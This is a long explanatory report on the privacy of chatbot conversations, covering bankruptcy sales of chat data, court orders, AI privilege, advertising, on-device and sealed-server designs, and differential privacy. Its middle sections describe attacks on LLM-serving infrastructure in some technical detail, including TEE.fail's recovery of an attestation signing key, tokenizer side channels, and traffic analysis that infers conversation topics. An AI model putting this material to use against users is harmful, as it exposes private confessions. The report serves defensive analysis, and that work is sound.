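The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered this problem in *In re 23andMe Holding Co.* in 2025, when the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its business. Texas argued that every policy in force when the company collected a customer's data should count, according to Mondaq's *23andMe bankruptcy update*. The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, also wanted to include promises made elsewhere on the company's website. The judge disagreed with both and looked only at the formal privacy policy in effect on the filing date. The judge reasoned that the test is mainly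 meant to decide quickly whether a case needs an ombudsman, and that nobody could review years of old policies and web pages in that time.

The judge acknowledged that a company could loosen its policy just before filing, but thought this would do limited damage. A court can appoint an ombudsman even when the statute doesn't require one, and the company must still obey other laws. The judge rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive policy freed it from state restrictions on selling personal data.

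The ruling does not bind the Delaware court. If Judge Shannon follows it, section 363(b)(1) would not let users rely on what the chatbots told them. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the Character.AI chatbot said it would share nothing without their permission. Users are more likely to remember that promise than a clause in a privacy policy, but it is not a formal policy. The promise may still be relevant under state laws against deceptive practices.

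The July change also matters less now to whether an ombudsman is appointed. Judge Shannon did not require one on 30 October, but the court later ordered an appointment, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, dates Lucy Thomson's appointment to 18 November. The policy's wording still affects whether the sale is consistent with it and whether users have grounds to say the company misled them.

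Under the Missouri ruling, bankruptcy does not release a company from all its privacy obligations. A lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly* compared bankruptcy to a card that lets a company "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". That is closer to the truth in practice, because a sale can close within weeks and users may have to enforce their rights against a new owner they know little about.

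### What 23andMe's customers got

The two sales raised similar objections, but the 23andMe buyer had agreed to much more specific privacy terms by the time of its hearing.

| | 23andMe, 2025 | Character.AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | DNA results and account details of about 13 million customers | Chat histories and account details from over 21 million US accounts, less those of minors |
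| Buyer | A nonprofit run by 23andMe's co-founder | A new company backed by an investment firm |
| Price | $305 million | Over $32 million |
| Announced privacy terms | Existing privacy policy, permanent right to delete data, no sharing with insurers, an advisory board | Accounts of under-18s excluded; a general commitment to existing standards |
| Outcome | Approved | Hearing on 7 and 8 December |

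Richards had recommended that 23andMe ask each customer for consent before transferring their data. As a second option, he suggested letting the buyer hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed. The judge required neither. The judge expected that if consent were required, the parties would instead have the buyer take over the existing company, without transferring any data. That change would have cost roughly $20 million and removed the extra privacy terms.

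Five states argued that their genetic privacy laws required separate consent anyway. 23andMe planned to move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary, and the judge ruled that neither step required consent under those laws. So even customers covered by a specific statute had no right to be asked. Chat logs aren't genetic data, so Ines would have to rely on more general privacy and consumer protection laws.

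Customers could still leave, and about 1.9 million people deleted their 23andMe accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing. Character.AI has likewise reminded users that they can delete their accounts or export their data. The judge in the 23andMe case noted that this remedy was limited, since some customers had lost their login details, ignored their email or died.

### A running service or a pile of data

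Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that Smirks and Pangs will continue to run the app, and that chat histories will move with it so users can keep their accounts and characters. It also says the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any associated data.

This is a reasonable defence. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may care more about losing it than about who owns the company. Without the chats, the buyer would have an app whose companions had no record of their users. Excluding minors' accounts also largely meets one of the states' main demands, which they made before the auction. But some buyers want only data. Smalley reports that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to use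 in training models.

The defence is weaker for people who have stopped using the app. Without the minors' accounts, about 19 million US accounts remain, but Character.AI had only 12 million monthly users worldwide. Even if all those users were American adults with one account each, about 7 million accounts would be idle in a typical month. Some of their owners will return, but the others have nothing to gain from the transfer. Richards's second option would suit the idle accounts. The buyer could store the chats without using them, then ask for consent if the owner logged in.

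The exclusion of minors also depends on the company having recorded users' ages correctly. The states warned in October that Character.AI might have recorded children as adults, in which case their chats would also go to the buyer.

It is also unclear which promises will bind the new owner. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that a buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy unless users agreed to change it. The states concluded that the opening contract imposed no such duty. The company's announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but does not mention deletion requests or resale. Judge Shannon could settle the matter by writing those duties into the order approving the sale.

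Excluding a child's chats from the sale would not remove what the company's models had learned from them, and the buyer is also getting the models. Jones reports that the states want the court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data. They cite FTC orders that required WW International and Everalbum to destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained personal data. Those orders are evidence that the remedy is possible, but they came from a consumer protection agency, not from a bankruptcy judge trying to raise money for creditors. According to the states, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from. If those records exist, the court could at least identify the affected models.

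### Court orders for ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit unrelated to users can also force a company to hand over their conversations. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and wanted users' chats as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles.

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise. When a consumer deleted a conversation that summer, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI kept a copy. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

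A court can go beyond preventing deletion and order a company to give conversations to the other side. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. The newspaper's side wanted the full sample because conversations that did not reproduce articles could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. He found that removing identifiers and restricting who could see the chats protected users well enough.

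A production order is very different from a leak because, under those restrictions, the newspaper's lawyers and experts may use the chats only for the case and cannot publish them freely. Removing identifiers is less reassuring for personal conversations because the remaining details can still identify someone, as Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues warned. Ines would have no practical way to object, since she is not a party to the lawsuit and would probably never learn that her chats were in the sample.

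### Police requests and a privilege for AI conversations

Police usually want one particular person's records, so removing identifiers would defeat the purpose of their request. OpenAI's published policy for US law enforcement requires a search warrant or its equivalent before the company hands over the content of conversations. A subpoena, which is easier to obtain, can be enough for account details. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported on what it believed was the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's data on a ChatGPT user. A judge must find probable cause before issuing a warrant, which protects Ines from casual curiosity, but police who get one can still obtain her confession.

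Companies can also contact the police themselves. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff review conversations flagged for plans to harm other people, and may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege". A legal privilege lets someone keep a confidential communication out of evidence even if it is relevant. If Ines told a therapist about her relapse, privilege could protect the conversation in a custody dispute, though there are exceptions. If she told a chatbot instead, her husband's lawyer could ask her or the company for the chat.

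The case for extending privilege to chatbot conversations starts from the reasons for protecting therapy. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts because treatment depends on trust. The Court also thought that refusing the privilege would yield little evidence, since patients who feared disclosure would not make the statements. Some people now use chatbots for the same purpose, often because they can't afford a therapist, and it seems unfair to give them less protection than people who can.

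But people already confide in chatbots without a legal privilege, as Karnam and colleagues' collection of ChatGPT histories shows. Refusing to protect chats might therefore discourage fewer people from confiding, and so lose courts less evidence, than refusing to protect therapy. However, some users may confide only because they wrongly believe the conversation is confidential, and a few well-publicised court cases could change their behaviour.

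Therapists and lawyers can lose their licences if they breach their professional duties. Chatbots are not licensed, and their operators may reserve the right to disclose what users write. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his legal situation were not privileged, because Claude was not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities.

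A broad privilege would also protect AI companies from scrutiny if they could invoke it themselves. Chat logs are central evidence in lawsuits by families who blame Character.AI's chatbots for a suicide, and the company could withhold them. Lawmakers could prevent this by giving the privilege only to the user, or to the user's estate after death. They could also make an exception for threats to other people. They would still have to decide which conversations the privilege covers, because a general assistant may handle a recipe, a tax question and a confession in the same chat.

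A narrow privilege for conversations in which someone seeks medical, psychological or legal help seems easier to defend than one for everything typed into a chatbot. But it would apply only to evidence in legal proceedings, so stopping a company from selling Ines's chats or using them to choose advertisements would require separate confidentiality rules.

### Advertising and regulators' cases

The online counselling service BetterHelp promised to keep its users' health information private. In a complaint announced in March 2023, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had shared email addresses, IP addresses and answers from its intake questionnaire with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. The service uploaded lists of users' email addresses so that Facebook could find those people, or others like them, and show them ads.

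BetterHelp hashed the email addresses before uploading them, but Facebook could hash its own users' addresses and look for matches, as CynoSure Prime did with guessed passwords. A person's presence on the list was sensitive even without anything they had said in therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising, without admitting wrongdoing. A companion app for people trying to stop drinking could expose Ines in the same way just by uploading her email address.

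In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the developer of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. More than two years later, in 2025, it fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not properly identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy policy and had lacked effective age checks.

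Some large companies now openly use conversations to target advertising. Since 16 December 2025 Meta has used people's interactions with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements in most countries. It excludes sensitive topics such as health, religion and sexual orientation. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It chooses the advertisements partly by the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, can also draw on past chats and memories. OpenAI said that advertisers would not see conversations and that it would not place advertisements near sensitive topics such as health. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would remain free of advertising.

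These policies are much better than BetterHelp's alleged conduct, because the company can choose an advertisement without giving the advertiser the chat. But if a campaign appears only in conversations about a particular subject, the advertiser can infer that anyone who clicks on it has probably discussed that subject.

Excluding sensitive topics also depends on software recognising them. A question about alcohol-free wine could look like a shopping query, even though Ines is asking because of her relapse. If she clicks on an advertisement and buys a bottle, the seller also gets her name and address.

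## Keeping memories on the device or in sealed servers

Ines's conversations can be sold, used for advertising or obtained by court order because the company keeps copies it can read. Developers can avoid this by storing the memories on her phone, encrypting them with a key only she holds, or running the model in a part of a server the company cannot inspect. The text still has to be readable wherever the model runs, because running a large model on encrypted text is still much too slow for everyday chat.

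### Where one message is readable

Suppose again that Ines writes in June that she dreads a wedding with an open bar, and the assistant retrieves her March confession to help it answer.

If everything is on the device, Ines's phone stores the chat log, the saved memories and the embedding index. The phone also retrieves the confession and runs a small model to write the reply, so no server receives the text. Ines, the app, the operating system and anyone who gets past the lock screen can read it on the phone.

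A developer can instead keep the memories on the phone and use a model in the cloud. The phone searches its own index, adds the confession to the June message and sends both. The company's server decrypts both on arrival, so the company can read them. Some of the thieves that Moore detected were copying prompts at this point. PayPerQ, a small chatbot service, keeps conversations on the user's device by default, according to Ahlborg's *Introducing Passkey-Encrypted Chats*. A company with this design never holds the whole archive, but it receives the passages most relevant to each question, which could add up to a lot over two years.

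PayPerQ's users could not see their old conversations when they switched devices, so the company added cloud storage with a key that only the user holds. The user's browser encrypts the history before uploading it, and the user unlocks it with a passkey, a login credential that replaces a password. Someone who steals the database can't read it. But the key protects only the stored history. To get an answer from an ordinary cloud model, the user's device still has to send the relevant passages in a form the model's server can read.

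A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the server's operator. Ines's phone encrypts the June message and the confession so that only this sealed area can decrypt them. The model processes the readable text there, and the company that owns the server sees only encrypted data. This design protects the memories only during processing, so the developer still has to decide where to keep them between messages.

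### What a phone or laptop can run

Phones have plenty of room for a long chat history. The average ChatGPT history in Karnam and colleagues' study was roughly 600,000 words, which would take up about 4 megabytes as plain text. An index with a 768-number embedding for each of the 2,750 turns, at 4 bytes per number, would take up about 8.4 megabytes.

The model is harder to fit. A typical model reads all its weights from memory to produce each token, which limits its speed:

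tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights.

A model with 3 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes. A phone that can read 60 gigabytes a second from memory could use it to produce up to 40 tokens a second, faster than most people read. A model with 70 billion weights would take up 35 gigabytes, more than a phone's memory. A laptop with enough memory and twice the phone's bandwidth would run it at about three tokens a second. Some models run faster because they use only part of their weights for each token. One of these is GPT-OSS-20B, the open model that Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned, which can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

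These models can summarise a note, rewrite a message or hold a simple conversation. According to *Google says new cloud-based “Private AI Compute” is just as secure*, Gemini Nano, the model on Google's Pixel phones, is improving but cannot match models on large servers. Apple also runs small models on its devices but sends the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, to servers. In a short, supportive exchange, Ines might notice little difference between a small model and a large one. The difference could matter much more if she asked whether she could safely stop drinking overnight, because sudden withdrawal can be dangerous and small models store fewer facts.

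### What local storage leaves exposed

When memories stay on users' devices, no open database can expose millions of people's conversations at once. A buyer like Smirks and Pangs would get no archive, and a court could not make the company produce chats it doesn't have. But a new owner could release an update that uploads the memories, so users still have to trust whoever controls the app.

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a searchable record of what appears on a PC's screen. It took screenshots every few seconds and kept the images and their text on the computer. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that the text was in an ordinary database that malware running under the user's account could read. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that extracted the data. Disk encryption did not prevent this, because the computer makes the files readable once the user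 logs in.

Microsoft postponed Recall in June 2024 and redesigned it. The version released in April 2025 stays off until the user turns it on, and it encrypts the screenshots. It decrypts them in an isolated part of the computer's memory after the user confirms their identity. This stops the simple copying, but a partner who knows the PIN may still get in. Recall could also capture Ines's conversation with a companion app on her PC, even if the app encrypts its own copies carefully.

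Infostealers are malware that searches a computer for passwords and other valuable data. In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that one had copied files from a victim's OpenClaw assistant, including an access token and the text files that held its instructions and memories. The malware collected many kinds of files and did not specifically target AI assistants. Programs on a laptop can often read most of the user's files, but phones keep each app's files separate, so malware on a phone usually has to exploit another security flaw to read another app's files.

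Local storage does little against an abusive partner. Ines's husband could never have broken into a company's database, but he may know her PIN, or he could install software that records her screen. With an online account, she could at least log the phone out from another device. If the memories are stored locally, she has no similar way to shut him out unless the app has its own lock.

Police who can unlock a seized phone don't need the company's help. Their chances of unlocking it depend on the phone's model and on whether the owner has unlocked it since it last restarted, because phones keep most files encrypted until that first unlock. Forensic tools may also recover conversations the user has deleted, as Keverenge reported.

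A phone's backup service can copy local memories to the cloud. Apple can decrypt iCloud backups unless the user has turned on Advanced Data Protection, so a court can order it to hand them over. A developer can exclude the memories from backups, but then a user who loses or breaks the phone loses them too. Memories encrypted with the user's own key are also lost if the user loses every copy of the key.

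Even a model that never uses the internet can leak a user's prompts through its processor's electromagnetic emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that measures these emissions, predicts the model's internal state from them, and reconstructs the prompt. The reconstructed prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the originals. But every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word, so a reconstruction could score well even if it got that word wrong. The attack recovered "pregnancy" but only "influen" from "influenza". An attacker would also have to measure the emissions while Ines was using the device, and it would be easier for her husband to read the screen over her shoulder.

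### How a phone checks a sealed server

Before Ines's phone sends anything to a sealed server, it needs evidence that the server has a genuine trusted execution environment and is running the expected software. Remote attestation provides that evidence. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the process in detail. In simplified form:

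1. When the server starts, its AMD processor computes a hash of the software it loads. Each layer of software then checks the next, down to the program that handles the request.
2. The phone sends the server a new random number.
3. The sealed area creates a pair of keys: a public key, which it sends to the phone, and a private key, which it keeps.
4. The processor signs a report with a key unique to that chip. The report contains the software hash and ties it to the public key and the phone's random number.
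5. The phone checks the signature against an AMD key built into the app. It also checks proof that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the software in a log, and that the software has not expired or been withdrawn.
6. If every check succeeds, the phone sets up an encrypted connection that only the sealed area can read. Otherwise, it sends no messages.

The random number prevents a server from reusing an old report. The log makes it harder for Meta to give one user a secretly altered program, because the phone rejects software that is not in the log and researchers can inspect all logged software.

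Attestation identifies a program but does not prove that it is safe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that, before launch, the security company found several flaws that compromised the system's privacy, and that Meta fixed them all. The auditors warn about unmeasured inputs, meaning anything the server loads that the signed hash does not cover. Altering one could change what the program does without changing the hash.

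Meta gives eligible researchers access to the software but keeps its models and system prompts private. Users also have to trust the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes, to carry out the checks.

### What Apple, Google, Meta and Confer remember

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out the rules for the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers may use personal data only to answer the request and must not keep it afterwards, even in logs. Apple's staff must have no access to the data, even while the server is processing it. Apple first built the system with its own chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension in 2026 to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Apple kept the same rules and still controlled the software, but planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

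Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Google says administrators cannot access the programs that process users' data. The system supports Magic Cue, a Pixel feature that shows personal information relevant to what is on the screen. InfoQ (2025) reports that the system uses AMD-based protection, but Google's technical brief describes the protection on the AI chips as Google's own and "comparable to" a typical trusted execution environment. Users therefore depend on Google for the AI chips, the data centre and the software. Apple's extended system, by contrast, requires evidence from at least two independent suppliers for the components that could be used to steal data.

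In May, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a private mode for its AI assistant that runs on Meta's Private Processing (Meta, 2026). Meta does not save these conversations, and messages disappear by default. The servers keep nothing between requests, so the phone resends the conversation history each time. An outside company, Fastly, relays the traffic and hides the phone's IP address from Meta.

Web search queries from an Incognito Chat can still leave the sealed area in readable form. If the model initiates a web search, it writes a query based on the prompt and relevant context, and the server sends that query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems and on to a search company. Meta limits queries to 100 characters and five per prompt, does not link them to the user's identity, and lets users see them or turn searching off. However, a query within the length limit could still contain sensitive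 details, since Ines's saved memory, "Relapsed in March after six years. Husband unaware.", is 51 characters long.

Other chatbots' incognito modes may be much less private than Meta's. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude's incognito conversations stay out of its history and memory, but Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default.

*Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026) describes Confer, an open-source assistant that combines sealed processing with storage that only the user can unlock. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the encryption key comes from the user's device, and people with the technical knowledge can check the code running on the server. Confer stores encrypted conversations and syncs them between devices. Dataconomy (2026) reports that free users get 20 messages a day and five active chats, while a $35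 monthly subscription removes these limits and adds "personalization features".

Confer is the only one of the four whose servers keep a user's history for later conversations, though this doesn't necessarily mean it extracts saved memories from that history. Apple's and Meta's servers don't keep requests after answering them, and Google designed its system to discard data when a session ends. An app can still give these systems long-term memory by storing memories on the phone and sending the relevant ones with each message. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* also notes that Meta's design limits memory and training.

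ChatGPT can summarise old chats while the user is asleep because OpenAI can read them. A sealed service would need the user's device to unlock the history first. Sealing also makes human review impossible unless the user shares the chat, though automated moderation can still run inside the sealed area. Neither sealing nor local storage prevents prompt injection or protects text that a company has already used for training.

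### Attacks on the sealed hardware

Companies promise that sealed servers hide data even from whoever runs the data centre, but the chip makers do not guarantee protection against hardware tampering. Two attacks published in 2025 use such tampering.

For the first attack, Battering RAM, researchers built a circuit board for less than €50 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. According to KU Leuven, where some of them work, the board manipulates the signals between the two to gain access to protected memory. The Hacker News reports that the researchers could read and alter protected data on Intel systems and plant a backdoor in a sealed machine on AMD systems. Someone with access to the data centre, such as a maintenance worker or a government agency, has to install the board, but the attack then leaves no trace.

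Battering RAM works only on servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory (SecurityWeek). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on newer servers with DDR5 memory. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, while an earlier estimate for this kind of attack was about $170,000. The attacker also has to take control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

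TEE.fail exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker who cannot decrypt a value can still recognise it when it appears again. The researchers used this to steal the key that signs Intel's attestation reports. To make a signature, the processor chooses a secret number k and uses pieces of it to look up entries in a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries as the processor wrote them, then watched which ones it read back. This revealed k. The signature itself contains the number

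s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n,

where d is the private signing key, h is a hash of the report, r is another part of the signature, and n is a fixed public number. An attacker who knows k can rearrange the formula to find the key:

d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n.

A single signature is therefore enough. With the stolen key, the researchers could produce valid Intel reports for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a different computer. A phone that relied on these reports alone would send Ines's confession to an ordinary server and display that server as sealed.

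In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said that physical attacks of this kind are outside what its protection covers. AMD and Arm said the same about Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They recommend that services accept only processors known to be in secure locations.

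Apple and Meta have adopted versions of this idea. Apple keeps a public record of all the Google Cloud hardware in its system, and Meta logs the identities of its authorised servers. A key stolen from an unlisted computer should therefore be useless. These records would not stop an attack on a listed server, but both companies also try to prevent anyone from directing a particular user to a particular server. An insider who tampered with one of Meta's servers could read whichever conversations reached it, but would have little chance of finding Ines's among them. None of the published experiments attacked Apple's, Google's or Meta's servers.

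In its paper, Meta acknowledges two other weaknesses in its hardware. The memory on its Nvidia chips is unencrypted, and so are the connections between those chips when a model needs several. Meta considers these weaknesses hard to exploit because the connections are very fast and nobody sells equipment that can intercept them. Such equipment may become available, since attacks on ordinary server memory have been getting cheaper.

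An operator may be able to recover users' prompts without opening the server. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack on sealed machines that use Intel's TDX technology. Before a model can read a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The operator's software cannot read the encrypted table, but it can detect which parts of memory the tokenizer uses. The attacker first sends known prompts to learn where each entry is, then reconstructs other people's prompts from the pattern of lookups. TDXRay's reconstructions were over 90% similar to the originals.

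Apple uses TDX in Google's data centres but says it does not rely on TDX alone to stop such attacks. It also requires the software outside the sealed machine to pass its checks, which should make it harder for an operator to install the tracing program. AMD does not promise protection against some similar attacks, and according to Meta's paper, developers may have to defend against them in software.

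### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone watching Ines's internet connection may learn what she is discussing without breaking the encryption or accessing the server. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but adds a nearly constant amount to the size of each piece, so an observer can estimate each piece's length. The observer can also see when each piece arrives.

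In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained programs to recognise a chosen topic from these sizes and times, and tested them on 28 models from major providers. For many of the models, the attack found 5–20% of the conversations about a topic such as money laundering without flagging any others, even when unrelated conversations outnumbered those on the topic by 10,000 to one. If the attack performed as well in practice, someone watching a million conversations, about 100 of them on the topic, would find 5 to 20 of the people discussing it and wrongly accuse nobody.

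The attacker needs access to the traffic, which an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network might have. They also have to choose the topic in advance and train a program to recognise it. This makes the attack better suited to finding people who discuss a forbidden subject than to reading a particular confession. Running the model on the phone prevents the attack because there is no traffic to watch, whereas a sealed server still exchanges encrypted traffic that the attacker can observe.

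McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections after the researchers reported the problem.

### Who can reach the memories in each design

The last column of the table applies if the service stores the user's history encrypted with a key that only the user holds, as Confer does.

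| Adversary | Everything on the device | Memory on the device, ordinary cloud model | Cloud storage with a user-held key, ordinary cloud model | Sealed server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker who copies the company's databases | Nothing | Any messages and retrieved memories the company logged | The same, plus an unreadable history | An unreadable history |
| Company or its buyer | Nothing, unless it changes the app | Whatever the phone sends to the model | Whatever the phone sends to the model | Nothing readable, unless it changes the app or defeats the protection; web searches may be an exception |
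| Court order to the company | Nothing | Any messages and memories the company logged | The same, plus an unreadable history | An unreadable history and account details |
| Insider who tampers with the server | Nothing | Whatever the server processes | Whatever the server processes | Possibly what that server processes, using an attack like Battering RAM or TEE.fail |
| Someone watching the network | Nothing | Possibly the topic | Possibly the topic | Possibly the topic |
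| Malware on the user's device | Potentially everything | Potentially everything | Potentially everything, once the user unlocks it | Potentially everything, once the user unlocks it |
| Partner who knows the PIN | Everything the app shows | Everything the app shows | Everything the app shows | Everything the app shows |
| Backup provider that can decrypt backups | The full history, if the backup includes it | The full history, if the backup includes it | Only local copies included in the backup | Only local copies included in the backup |

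## Differential privacy: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

Local storage and sealed servers control who can read Ines's messages, but a model trained on them may still reveal their contents. Differential privacy, introduced by Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues in 2006, addresses this risk by setting a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person's data can change a computation's output. The computation can be a single count or the training of a whole model.

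### The definition

Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that is identical except that Ines's data is missing. Let M be a computation that includes some randomness, such as a training program that adds noise, and let S be any set of possible results. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

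P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under this rule, including Ines's data cannot make any result much more likely than it would be without her data. The rule also applies with D and D′ swapped, so her data cannot make any result much less likely either. ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

Suppose an attacker examines the finished model to find out whether Ines was in the data. If we ignore δ, the definition limits how far the model can shift the attacker's odds:

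odds afterwards ≤ e^ε × odds beforehand.

An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion has odds of 1 to 99. The table shows how high that suspicion can rise.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The definition also limits the membership inference attacks described earlier. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of the people in the data.

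Xu's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gives a common rule of thumb that, with a small δ, a model's guarantee is reasonable at ε = 10 and strong at ε = 1. The table shows that ε = 10 allows near certainty, which makes "reasonable" look generous. But these figures are upper bounds, and the proofs typically assume an attacker who knows every other record and sees the model after every training step. Most real attackers know far less, so a model with ε = 8 may resist attacks that its guarantee does not rule out. In that case, the evidence of safety comes mainly from tests against known attacks rather than from the proof.

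The number δ allows the limit to fail slightly. For example, a program that publishes each person's full record with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. With a million users, it would still expose about 1,000 of them. Developers therefore need a δ far below one divided by the number of users.

Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning about people in general. If thousands of other users' chats show that people who dread open bars have often stopped drinking, the model can guess that Ines, who dreads them, has stopped drinking, whether or not it trained on her messages.

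### How DP-SGD trains a model

The usual way to train a model privately is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would affect the loss on an example. DP-SGD limits the gradients and blurs them:

1. The program picks a random batch of B examples.
2. It computes the gradient g of each example separately.
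3. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a limit C: g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divides by B.
5. It adjusts the weights using this noisy average, counts the privacy budget spent so far, and starts again with a new batch.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with C = 1, σ = 1 and three examples in the batch.

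| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's message with the clinic's number | (3.0, 4.0) | 5.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A greeting | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| A question about films | (0.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.0, 0.5) |

The unusual message has by far the largest gradient, and clipping cuts it to a fifth of its length. The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.9), or (0.3, 0.1) without Ines. If the random noise is (−0.7, 1.1), the total becomes (0.2, 2.0), which the program divides by three. That noisy total is about 2.6 times as likely with Ines's message in the batch as without it, so it is only weak evidence that her message was included. Occasionally the noise will produce a total that reveals much more, which is one reason the guarantee needs a δ.

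With three examples, the noise drowns out anything useful. In a large batch, the gradients reinforce each other where the examples agree, while the noise stays the same size. Large models need very large batches, because the program adds noise to every weight. For a model with d weights, the noise in the average has a typical length of

σC√d / B.

For a model with a billion weights, σ = 0.61 and a batch of 518,000, the total noise in the averaged update is about 4% of the clipping limit. With a batch of 1,000, it would be 19 times the limit. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, also note that added noise does more harm as models grow.

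Each step uses some of the privacy budget. The simplest accounting sums the ε of every step, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 each add up to 10. Better methods give a much smaller provable total, partly because an attacker cannot tell which random batches contained Ines's message.

### Messages or people

The scope of the guarantee depends on what is missing from D′. It covers single messages if D′ lacks one message (record-level privacy), or everything Ines wrote, taken together, if D′ lacks all of it (user-level privacy).

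Suppose a company trains with ε = 0.1 per message, which looks excellent in the table above. Ines has mentioned her drinking in 80 messages. Removing them one at a time takes 80 steps, and each can change a result's probability by a factor of e^0.1, so together they can change it by e^8. The attacker's 1% could then rise to 97%. In general, protection for k records weakens from ε to kε. The simple rule also multiplies δ by

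(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1),

which is about 28,000 in this example. Ganesh and Charles proved a better bound for DP-SGD, in which protection weakens roughly in proportion to the number of examples per user. The earlier general-purpose calculation had implied exponential weakening. Even with the better bound, the people who confide most get the weakest protection.

A developer can give every user the same guarantee in two ways. One is to cap the number of records per user and add enough noise to cover that many records. The other is to sample users at random instead of records, then average each user's gradients and clip the average, so that a person with 5,000 messages can move the model no further than a person with five.

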